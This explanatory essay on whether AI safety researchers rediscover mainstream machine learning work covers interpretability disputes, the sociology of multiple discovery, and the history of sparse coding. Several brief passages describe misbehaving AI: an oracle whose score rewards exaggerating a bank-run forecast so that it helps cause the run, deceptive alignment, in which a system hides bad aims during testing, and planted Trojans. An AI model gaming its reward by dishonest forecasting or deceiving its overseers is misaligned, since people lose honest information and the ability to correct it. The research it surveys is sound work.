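# Rediscovery between AI safety and machine learning: wasted effort or independent confirmation?

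## What is being called rediscovery, and who says it is a problem?

Machine learning is the study of computer systems that improve at a task by training on data. AI safety is research on how to prevent harm from such systems, especially advanced ones that people may find hard to control. The two fields share people, methods and subject matter, but they developed partly apart, and researchers in one have sometimes arrived at ideas that the other had already published, often under a different name. Rediscovery means reaching such an idea independently. Critics see it as duplicated work that a literature search would have prevented. Others see some value in it, because when two groups reach the same conclusion separately, each may have more reason to believe it. Much of the argument concerns interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs, and in particular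 mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the explanation in the network's internal computations.

### Two communities

The AI safety community consists of researchers who work on harms from advanced AI and who share forums, funders and organisations. Mainstream machine learning here means research that appears mainly at the field's conferences and in its journals, whatever its motive. Many people belong to both. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors from Apollo Research, a safety non-profit, as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT.

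Money and habit divide the communities more than subject does. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a world of non-profits and training programmes that depends on a small circle of donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. The largest name in that circle, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes from fairly close by.)

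Mainstream researchers send their papers to conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS, and those who study language also use the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Safety researchers often post first, and sometimes only, on the forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Speed is one reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported other reasons in 2023: safety researchers already work with the people they want to talk to, they do not know how to write machine learning papers, and they are busy and nobody wants to write them.

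Academics can miss a forum post whose contents they would have recognised at once, because no outside reviewer has had to read it, no conference proceedings list it, and, by Krueger's account, some established researchers think too poorly of LessWrong to take it seriously. Safety researchers miss conference papers for a different reason. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the part of machine learning that deals with text) had published analyses of language models' internals as early as 2016, so a newcomer who follows such a guide misses about five years of work.

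### Casper's charge

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT and later one of Sharkey's co-authors, made the complaint from inside AI safety. In a post in his 2023 forum series, "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", he charged that safety-motivated interpretability researchers had reinvented, renamed or repeated work that already existed outside their circle. He had often heard people in that circle advise juniors to dive into projects and not to spend much time reading.

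Casper's main example, which he explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2023), is research on polysemanticity and superposition. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A layer exhibits superposition if it represents concepts as directions that are not all at right angles, so that activity for one concept leaks into another. Casper said machine learning researchers had spent much of the 2010s on something very similar called disentanglement, whose ideal is a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts. Anthropic's researchers had proposed reducing polysemanticity with the softmax linear unit, a rule for computing a neuron's output that makes neurons compete. Casper identified this as lateral inhibition, which disentanglement researchers had already tried, along with quite a few methods that work differently.

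Two further examples involve program synthesis and computer security. To explain a network mechanistically, a researcher proposes a program that the network might be running and then tests the proposal. Casper argued that coming up with the program is about as hard as program synthesis, an old branch of computer science that tries to write programs automatically, and that safety researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing toy problems whose answers a person can guess. He also compared deceptive alignment, in which a system hides bad aims during testing, with Trojans from the security literature, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker plants in a model and that a rare input triggers.

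Filan challenged the superposition example. He said that one of the original papers discusses the relation to disentanglement, and that the paper on softmax linear units mentions lateral inhibition by name, so it hardly seems to be a case of reinvention. Casper agreed that the citations exist and that the researchers probably knew the earlier work. He was worried about the wider community, where people hear about softmax linear units but not about the alternatives. When Filan asked which outside work deserved more attention, Casper admitted that he didn't have an equally good answer, but he mentioned a list he had made of 21 or 22 papers with practical value for finding or fixing faults in models. Most were by people who were not typical members of the safety community. The list is subjective, as Casper said, but his evidence supports the claim that outside work is underread much better than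 it supports the posts' claim that ideas were reinvented.

Readers also replied under the posts. One wrote that two groups often work on the same idea under two names, that the difference in perspective can help, and that Casper should produce an older paper that made the same points with similar experiments. Another defended reinvention, arguing that nobody draws every consequence of what they already know and that working out a result again teaches a person how to get such results. A third thought the comparison with program synthesis was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Casper, who posts as scasper, accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that it had been in these cases. He wrote that the vocabulary of superposition had created "generational confusion". He did not name an older paper of the kind the first reader had asked for,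 and said instead that the newer work had started a line of research that caused confusion and redundant effort.

By May 2024 his complaint had changed. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024), Casper reviewed Anthropic's latest paper on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. He praised the experiments but objected that the paper left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a neuron appears to represent a single concept but does not. He also objected that Anthropic skips the peer review that would normally catch such an omission, and that it had not compared its method with existing techniques for changing what a model does. This last objection is the easiest of his to check, because readers can look for the comparison in the paper.

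### One word, two histories

Casper blames insularity. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the NLP side, give accident a larger part in their history. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, at OpenAI, in a series of posts about vision models. Interpretability in vision then mostly meant saliency, which highlights the pixels that matter most to a model's output, and saliency had come under growing suspicion. Olah wanted a name that distinguished his study of circuits, an approach that was new within vision, from saliency.

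In 2021 members of the group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. NLP researchers had already been interpreting these models for years. They had studied attention maps and single neurons, and built probes, small classifiers that test what information a model's activations contain. They had run a popular workshop since 2018 and had their own track at the main ACL conference from 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' goals and methods for language models simply continued those of an existing field.

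Some of the failure to notice NLP research had nothing to do with safety. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020 referred to the leading vision conference as to any ACL conference, so a vision researcher with no interest in catastrophic risk could easily have missed the same NLP papers. But the safety newcomers' habits made the problem worse. Many came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they believed that language models threatened human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. When they began to appear at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year to reinvent probing again. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper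 ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), defenders replied that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour than the older work had. Saphra and Wiegreffe concede that this was true in at least one case. Earlier papers had described individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, whereas the research on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern.

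The dispute is harder to settle because "mechanistic" has four meanings, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. It can describe work that establishes the causal steps inside a network, any work that looks inside one, whatever a particular group of people produces, or all interpretability research. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the field, classed activation patching (swapping one internal activation for another to see what changes) as mechanistic, but put the paper he credited for the technique in a different category. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by the lead authors' background and connections, so in their usage "mechanistic interpretability rediscovered NLP" means that one community of researchers repeated another's work. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts the earlier NLP and vision research as part of the field, which would mean that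 researchers forgot some of their own field's papers.

The groups have since moved closer but have not agreed on what the work is for. In August 2025, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were preparing a joint meeting of academic and industry researchers. For that meeting, Potts (2025) advised the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to "diversify away from AI safety", arguing that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer.

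### Five different accusations

"You have rediscovered our work" can mean at least five things. Telling them apart requires checking dates, citations, personal contacts and definitions.

An idea has been independently rediscovered if an earlier publication describes it, the definitions match, and the later author had not learned of it from print or a colleague. The last condition is the hardest to establish, and a missing citation is weak evidence for it. For example, a reader of Casper's posts asked why the developers of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, had not engaged with closely related research by Atticus Geiger and others. One developer replied that they had known the research well, considered it importantly different, and forgotten to cite it.

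In simultaneous discovery, two groups make the same discovery so close together in time that neither could have learned from the other. The relevant dates are those of first drafts and talks, which often come months before publication. Activation patching may be an example, since Saphra and Wiegreffe credit its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Confirming this would require finding out whether the two groups had been in touch.

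Renaming with citation involves no discovery, because the author knew the older idea and said so. Superposition looks like a case of this, given what Casper conceded to Filan, except that the old and new definitions differ slightly. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents one concept as equal activity in both neurons and another as equal and opposite activity. Each neuron responds to both concepts, so the neurons are polysemantic and the layer falls short of the one-to-one ideal. But the two directions are perpendicular, so by Casper's definition the layer shows no superposition. Adding a third concept forces the directions to overlap, because a plane can't contain three mutually perpendicular lines. Superposition refers to this crowding, which is one of several causes of entanglement, and that seems a fair reason to have a new word.

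Borrowing without citation is the most serious of the five, and showing that it happened requires positive evidence of contact, such as a shared seminar, an acknowledgement, or an earlier paper in which the same author cites the source. Casper did not accuse anyone of it in his interview with Filan.

Some resemblances fail on inspection or hold only after someone adjusts a definition. Casper's comparison of deceptive alignment with Trojans depends on such an adjustment. The early posts on deceptive alignment described a system that has a model of itself and its overseers and actively misleads them. Casper drops that requirement and keeps only the idea of faults that rare inputs trigger and that testing will probably miss. His definition makes the two problems nearly identical, but they overlap only partly under the original one, and a commenter raised roughly this objection. Filan challenged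 the comparison of interpretability with program synthesis, pointing out that an interpretability researcher already has the network's weights and does not start from a bare specification. Casper agreed that working from the weights is more like translating between programming languages, so interpretability still resembles a neighbouring field, but a different one.

### Predictions that change what they predict

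In the cases so far, safety researchers came second, but they may have come first in studying predictions that influence their own outcomes. Safety writers have long considered the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions or makes forecasts. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published on it in 2012. People act on an oracle's answers, and their actions can change what it predicted. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke addressed this influence in a paper that first appeared in 2017. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave machine learning a general theory of such predictions, which they named performative prediction.

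*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) summarises the formal idea. Deploying a prediction rule h produces a distribution D(h) of people and outcomes, and the theory puts almost no restriction on how D depends on h. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each rule is evaluated on the distribution it produces. A rule is performatively stable if no other rule does better on the distribution it produces, so retraining changes nothing.

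Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They cite Armstrong and O'Rorke alongside Perdomo's group for the basic idea. They motivate their setting with oracle AI and call it a special case of performative prediction. In this setting, a forecaster reports a probability p, and the report changes the forecaster's own belief to f(p). The report is honest if it is a fixed point, meaning p = f(p).

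Their example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. If the AI announces probability p, the real probability becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so only forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent match the real probability. The AI is judged by the quadratic score, a standard rule under which honest forecasts score highest on average as long as forecasts don't influence the outcome. The honest forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent each score 0.82 on average. A forecast that a run is certain averages 0.89, the highest possible score in this example, because it frightens enough readers to push the real probability to 94.6 per cent. An AI that maximises its score would therefore exaggerate the danger of a run and help to cause one.

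This is a small example of the safety writers' worry, and it shows how the two literatures differ. Researchers in performative prediction take the loss as given and look for a model that performs well on it. Oesterheld and colleagues ask which scoring rule would reward honesty. For forecasts with two outcomes and a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence events, they can design rules under which the best report is arbitrarily close to honest. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

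The 2020 theory may have been a rediscovery. The safety papers came out about three years earlier, but we can't tell from the dates whether Perdomo's group had read them. The two literatures did not stay separate for long. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) cites both papers, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also cites work from both literatures.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern described the phenomenon before either community did, and before he and John von Neumann founded game theory. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts that Morgenstern thought it invalidated economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority would disturb the economy it described. Three later scholars answered that a forecast can in principle account for its own effect, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues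 rely on the same condition to guarantee a fixed point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, credits Morgenstern, Robert Merton and Herbert Simon, and presents his result as a modern answer to their question. On this evidence, both communities inherited a problem from social science, and each added something to it. Even so, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) finds it necessary to deny that the field merely repackages Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

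### Waste and confirmation

The most serious argument that rediscovery is wasteful concerns lost lessons rather than hurt feelings about citations. People who reinvent a method don't learn how it has failed before. NLP researchers, for example, found through their own mistakes that probes need controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that without careful design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Anyone who reinvents the probe has to learn this again, perhaps after publishing. The waste is worst for the safety researchers themselves. Many of them expect dangerous systems within years, so by their own reckoning they have the least time to spend months on a result they could have found in a few days of reading.

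The case for treating rediscovery as confirmation is that a group which reads everything its neighbours write cannot check their work independently, because its agreement may be imitation. When people with other training and other reasons for looking find the same structure in a network, shared fashion explains less of the agreement, and the reality of the structure explains more. Casper himself gave Filan the best analogy for this side. Turing machines and the lambda calculus are definitions of computation that look nothing alike but turned out to be equivalent, and he thought science had arguably learned more from having both. If that is right, the isolation that critics deplore also makes the second discovery valuable, and a field that ended it would avoid duplicated work but lose an independent check on its results.

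## How often do scientists discover the same thing separately, and why?

Casper's complaint implies a comparison with other fields. Safety researchers who rediscover others' findings look careless if this hardly ever happens elsewhere, but they are behaving normally if it happens in every field. For about a century, sociologists have been trying to work out how often scientists repeat each other's discoveries.

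William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the first famous list of simultaneous discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). It contains 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, returned to the subject about forty years later. He called such cases "multiples", and discoveries that only one person makes "singletons". With his colleague Elinor Barber, he studied 264 multiples. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives their dates as 1600 to 1950. Merton explained in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that the evidence for multiples lies in diaries, letters, notebooks, scientific papers and biographies.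 He also noticed that his own thesis was a multiple. His partial list of people who had stated it before him includes Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

Merton knew that biographies and memories are weak evidence that a discovery was independent. He and Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud was interested in who had an idea first, although Ernest Jones had written in his biography of Freud that he never was. Discoverers can also be wrong about where their own ideas came from. Freud admitted that many of his apparently original ideas came from sources he had long forgotten. If discoverers can't always tell whether they got an idea from somebody else, a sociologist reading their letters decades later will misclassify some cases too.

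### Merton's reversal

Merton argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that singletons are the cases that need a special explanation, though most people had treated multiples as curiosities. One of his examples, given in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again without access to his work. Merton also argued that scientists care a great deal about being first, which makes sense if they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon. Many singletons would then be discoveries that other scientists would have made too, had the first publication not stopped them. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments.

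Merton still thought genius mattered. He argued that other people would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all.

Almost nothing could count against the reversal. If someone points to a discovery made only once, Merton can reply that its publication stopped others from making it too. He himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", as quoted in Whitty's *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014). A longer list of multiples doesn't test the hypothesis either, because it leaves out the discoveries that nobody duplicated. The economist Matt Clancy makes this point in *How common is independent discovery?* and looks instead for studies that start from a whole population of scientists, papers or patents.

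### From lists to rates

In one of the earliest such studies, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966, asking whether another scientist had ever published their discovery before they could. By Clancy's account, 63 per cent said this had happened at least once and 16 per cent said more than once. In *Competition in Science* (1974), Hagstrom adds that about a third worried about it happening to their current work, and that it happened most to scientists who published a lot and were often cited.

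The 63 per cent figure covers whole careers, and the risk on any single project is much lower. Hagstrom also asked about current projects, and 1.2 per cent of respondents said that someone had already beaten them. Clancy assumes that the average project was half finished, which puts the risk over a complete project at about 2.5 per cent. That is roughly consistent with the career figure, since a scientist who runs that risk on each of 40 projects has about a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

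Later studies using quite different methods found rates close to the project figure. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared data bank, usually in confidence, before they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on the same protein. Clancy reports that this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine. In 197 of 3,488 cases, or 5.6 per cent, more than one paper introduced the same word in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more realistic. This study is the most relevant here, because a new word in evolutionary medicine usually meant that someone had brought in a concept from another field.

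The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013 the US patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed substantially the same invention. Even if all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 involved real duplicates, they affected only about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

All of these studies count near-simultaneous discovery, but most alleged cases in AI safety involve a gap of several years. Late rediscovery is harder to measure because people who learn of a result stop looking for it. Clancy estimates that others reinvent up to 8 per cent of patented inventions over a later decade. He bases this on patents that examiners cited to block later applications, which the applicants then abandoned, and he doesn't put much weight on it. Some applicants may have been adapting a patent they knew about, and other inventors may have found the existing patent in time and never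 applied.

Clancy also asks what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent, so rediscovery is far from inevitable. But this calculation treats all ideas alike, and he concludes overall that duplication is relatively common for ideas that people can see will be important and uncommon for the rest.

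### Whether it is the same discovery

Every count of repeated discoveries depends on judging that two findings are the same, and the historian Thomas Kuhn questioned that judgement in one of the best-known cases. His 1959 paper examined twelve "pioneers" whom historians had treated as simultaneous discoverers of energy conservation, the principle that energy changes form but never appears or disappears. Kuhn wrote that what we see "is not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" but the rapid and disorderly appearance of experiments and concepts from which other people soon assembled the theory. The twelve seem to have discovered the same thing because we read their work with the finished theory in mind.

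*Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history of science meeting in Edinburgh in July 2026, also casts doubt on their independence. It widens the group to twenty and finds that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. Julius Robert Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845, for example, were much better known than historians had thought. A common stimulus also partly explains why some of them agreed. The chemist Justus Liebig wrote a confused critique of the "vital force" that supposedly animates living things, and it prompted both Mayer and Hermann Helmholtz to think about how organisms produce heat and do work.

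Even in mathematics, where a theorem has an exact statement, independent discoveries often match only loosely. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved a theorem that founded the study of which problems are hard for computers. At about the same time Leonid Levin, in Moscow, found a result that Whitty calls "roughly equivalent". Whitty's best example of an independent discovery is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. They appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713, and historians who looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures think the discoveries were independent.

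Li, Lin and Wu try to avoid case-by-case judgement by using citations from 40 million journal articles. They look for papers that displaced an older one, meaning that later authors cite the new paper without citing what it built on. If several papers displaced the same older paper, they count the group as a multiple. Papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church form such a group, since both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper.

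This seems too generous, because a shared starting point shows that people were working on related problems, but they may have found different things. Li and colleagues also present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent proposers of the double helix, alongside James Watson and Francis Crick, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model. The measure can also err in the other direction. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the index treats later papers that cite both as building on older work, and can miss the breakthrough.

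### A model with nothing but chance

Merton argued that once existing knowledge provides the preconditions for a discovery, several people will make it independently. The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance alone might produce the same pattern of repeated discoveries, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the idea.

Suppose that 100 people are working on a problem and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of solving it. On average one will succeed, but the actual number may be zero or more than one. When many people each have a small, independent chance, the number of successes closely follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k successes is e^−m × m^k / k!, where m is the average number of successes.

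Nobody succeeds with probability e^−m, and exactly one person succeeds with probability m e^−m. The chance that someone makes the discovery is therefore 1 − e^−m. Among the discoveries that people do make, the share with more than one discoverer is

(1 − e^−m − m e^−m) / (1 − e^−m).

| Average successes (m) | Chance that someone makes the discovery | Share of discoveries made that are multiples | Surplus successes per 100 possible discoveries |
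|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 37 |
| 2 | 86% | 69% | 114 |
| 3 | 95% | 84% | 205 |

Multiples are common in this model even though no discovery is inevitable. With m = 1, more than two in five of the discoveries that are made are multiples, yet more than a third of the possible discoveries are never made. A list like Ogburn and Thomas's can't show those missed discoveries, because it includes only discoveries that someone made.

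The last column shows that duplication is partly a result of making discovery more likely. When m rises from 1 to 2, a hundred possible discoveries yield a hundred additional successes, of which about 23 are new and 77 are repeats. A funder who halved the effort to avoid this apparent waste would lose more than a quarter of the discoveries. Merton similarly warned in 1963, without the arithmetic, that if funders support only one attempt at a problem, its solution may become "anything but inevitable".

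We can test the model against lists that contain only multiples by comparing the number of discoveries with two, three and four discoverers. Under the Poisson formula, triples are m/3 times as common as doubles, and quadruples are m/4 times as common as triples. If m = 1, we should expect about 33 triples, 8 quadruples and fewer than 2 quintuples for every 100 doubles.

In 1978, Simonton found that the Poisson curve predicted almost all of the variation in two lists of multiple discoveries, Merton's and Ogburn and Thomas's (*Select Publication Abstracts*). He inferred that both lists probably missed many multiples, especially those with few discoverers, and that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely. In 1979, he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, using four tests to compare chance, individual genius and the zeitgeist (the intellectual climate of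 the time) as explanations. Chance came out best, followed by the zeitgeist.

Li and colleagues, however, found more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson curve predicts, both in their own citation data and in three other collections, including Merton's and a list of 1,434 multiples that they credit to Simonton. The two results can both be right because doubles and triples make up most of any list. A curve can therefore account for nearly all the variation and still miss the rare cases with six or eight discoverers.

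We should also expect a long tail if m differs from one problem to the next. Whitty gives the example of a conjecture about colouring graphs, which two sets of mathematicians made independently in the 1970s. The conjecture had a high m, since many people were studying graph colourings and it was within their reach. The proof, which came in a 1998 doctoral dissertation, had a low m because it relied on difficult machinery that only a small and well-coordinated group had mastered. Whitty thinks the chance of anyone else proving it that year was very remote.

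Differences of this kind could also explain why Merton had the impression of constant duplication when modern rates are a few per cent. Among ideas that are discovered at all, those with m = 0.1 are multiples 5 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for those with m = 3. Historians mostly write about famous discoveries, which many people were often trying to make. Chance may still decide who succeeds at each problem, but the state of the field determines m, so a good part of Merton's explanation still holds.

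### When the news gets out

The simple chance model assumes that researchers never hear about each other's results, but real researchers read journals and usually drop a problem once someone has solved it. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner built a rival account on this fact, and one of their two 1983 papers is called *Multiple Discoveries in Science: A Test of the Communication Theory*. They argue that communication limits duplication, so the number of multiples depends on how fast news travels as well as on how many people could have made the discovery. Simonton (1986) replied with an analysis of their model in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*.

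Counting multiples can't settle the matter, because the same count is consistent with discoveries that nearly depended on one team and with discoveries that another team was about to make. Suppose that independent solutions to a problem arrive at an average rate of r per year, and that everyone else stops L years after the first one, when they read about it. The number of extra solutions then has a Poisson distribution with mean rL, so the share of multiples is 1 − e^−rL. For structural biology's 2.9 per cent, rL must be about 0.03. If the news takes a year to spread, the next independent solution would have taken about 34 years on average. If the news takes a month, that average falls to less than three years.

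Dates and changes in communication are more informative. If communication matters, duplicates should cluster before news of the discovery spreads, later ones should come mainly from people the news didn't reach, and faster disclosure should reduce the number of duplicates. A change in American patent law allowed a test of the last prediction. In 2000 the patent office began to publish most applications after 18 months, instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent, sometimes for years. Lück and colleagues, whose study Clancy describes, found that earlier disclosure cut the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. Communication therefore reduces duplication, but most of the overlap remained because inventors either didn't search or searched badly.

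Communication can stop scientists from repeating each other's work, but evidence from wartime suggests that it also keeps them working on similar topics. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers and found that the two sides worked on less and less similar topics each year until the war ended. Titles are a crude guide to what a paper found, but the Cold War gives similar evidence. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold built up areas of mathematics in Moscow that American mathematicians worked on much less. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work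 on similar problems.

Communication seems to prevent duplicate discoveries by spreading news of results, but also to encourage them, because researchers in regular contact come to share the problems and methods that lead to the same results. Two groups that rarely talk may ask such different questions that they duplicate each other less often than two groups that talk a little.

### Backpropagation

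Researchers have rediscovered backpropagation, the central method of machine learning, several times. It calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error, working backwards from the output with the chain rule of calculus, so that training can adjust all the weights together. Control engineers published closely related methods in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general procedure in a 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, as a way to track rounding errors in long computations. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 Harvard dissertation and had applied it to neural networks by the early 1980s. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*, which cited LeCun but neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos.

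Kuhn's objection applies to backpropagation too. Linnainmaa's thesis contains the algorithm for the derivatives but no network that learns, and Rumelhart and colleagues demonstrated that networks trained in this way develop useful internal representations. Their 1986 paper was therefore more than a rediscovery, but it was not the invention of backpropagation, because earlier work went back at least 16 years.

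Computing has other examples. Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it, but Whitty notes that Ray Solomonoff had reached the idea before him, in the early 1960s. Sometimes a result goes unnoticed because nobody needs it yet. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979, and Peter Neumann later showed that most of it was already in a book Camille Jordan published in 1870. Whitty quotes Peter Cameron's explanation that the theorem wasn't much use until mathematicians were completing a classification of finite groups. Linnainmaa's method may have gone unnoticed in 1970 for the same reason, since few people were then trying to train networks with several layers.

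The history of backpropagation shows that rediscovery also happens outside AI safety. But it is a single famous case, so it can't tell us how often rediscovery happens. Ogburn and Thomas's list and Casper's examples can't either, because neither includes the total number of findings from which the cases were drawn. The rates of 2 to 3 per cent come from other sciences and mostly concern findings made at nearly the same time. To show that safety researchers rediscover more often than machine learning researchers do, a critic would have to draw random samples of papers from both fields and search equally hard for precedents for each.

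## Did safety researchers reach their ideas independently?

Until someone draws those samples, the best evidence is the history of particular ideas. Interpretability is a good place to look because many of the accusations concern it and its papers usually discuss earlier work. Three of its ideas have long published histories: sparse autoencoders, experiments that swap a network's internal activations, and steering vectors.

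### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A layer of a neural network responds to an input with a list of numbers, x, one for each neuron. Sparse coding tries to rewrite every such list as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set. If the directions are the columns of a matrix D, and the vector f records how much of each one to use, then x ≈ Df. Researchers call D a dictionary, and they choose D and f to minimise

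‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

on average over many examples. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its strength.

The penalty is essential when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than x has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, D contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and x is (0.71, 0.71). Adding 0.71 of each of the first two directions gives x exactly, and so does the third direction alone. The penalty is 1.42λ in the first case and λ in the second, so the method picks the third direction, representing x as one thing rather than two.

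Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the method in *Nature* in 1996. They applied it to small patches of natural images and got directions that looked like short edges at various angles, much like the patterns that cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to.

Two decades later, Arora, Li and colleagues applied it to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software, in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). A word with several meanings, such as "tie", gets only one vector. They proved that, under a simplified model of how text arises, the vector for "tie" is close to a weighted average of the vectors its meanings would have had as separate words. Each meaning's weight is its share of the word's uses, so if three quarters of the uses referred to clothing, that meaning would have a weight of 0.75. They tested this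 by merging random pairs of words into artificial words with two meanings. For one standard type of embedding, the cosine similarity between the predicted and real vectors (1 would mean the same direction) was 0.91 when they merged ten pairs and 0.77 when they merged 30,000.

The team then used sparse coding to recover the meanings. They found about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and wrote each word's vector as a sum of a few of them. They described the meanings as lying in "linear superposition", said their optimisation was just sparse coding, and cited Olshausen and Field. They also credited Faruqui and colleagues with using sparse coding on word embeddings in 2015.

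By 2021 researchers were applying the method to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, trained one dictionary on activations from all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. Olshausen was a co-author, so the paper is linked to the 1996 work by a shared author as well as by citations. One direction in the dictionary responded to "left" as a verb ("he left the house") but not to other uses of the word. By layer 4, the activation of this direction alone identified the verb with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT with extra training in labelling parts of speech.

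In September 2022, safety researchers Elhage, Hume and colleagues asked in *Toy Models of Superposition* why a network would store things this way. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore it. If v is the list and W is the matrix that compresses it, the restored list is ReLU(WᵀWv + b), where b is a learned offset and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

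With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were usually present. It represented more of them, in overlapping directions, when they were rare. Overlap causes most of its error when two features occur together, which seldom happens with rare features, and the offset and ReLU can remove small errors. Without the ReLU, the network never used superposition.

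Elhage and colleagues wrote that "feature superposition isn't a novel idea" and named Arora's paper as the earliest reference they knew of to superposition in artificial networks. They claimed as their new contributions an unambiguous demonstration that superposition occurs in networks and a theory of when it does. They also used a standard result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from few measurements, to derive an upper bound on how many features a layer can hold. The result is that recovering a list of n numbers, of which at most k are nonzero, takes on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. They thought that finding the features in a trained network looked like a fairly standard sparse coding problem.

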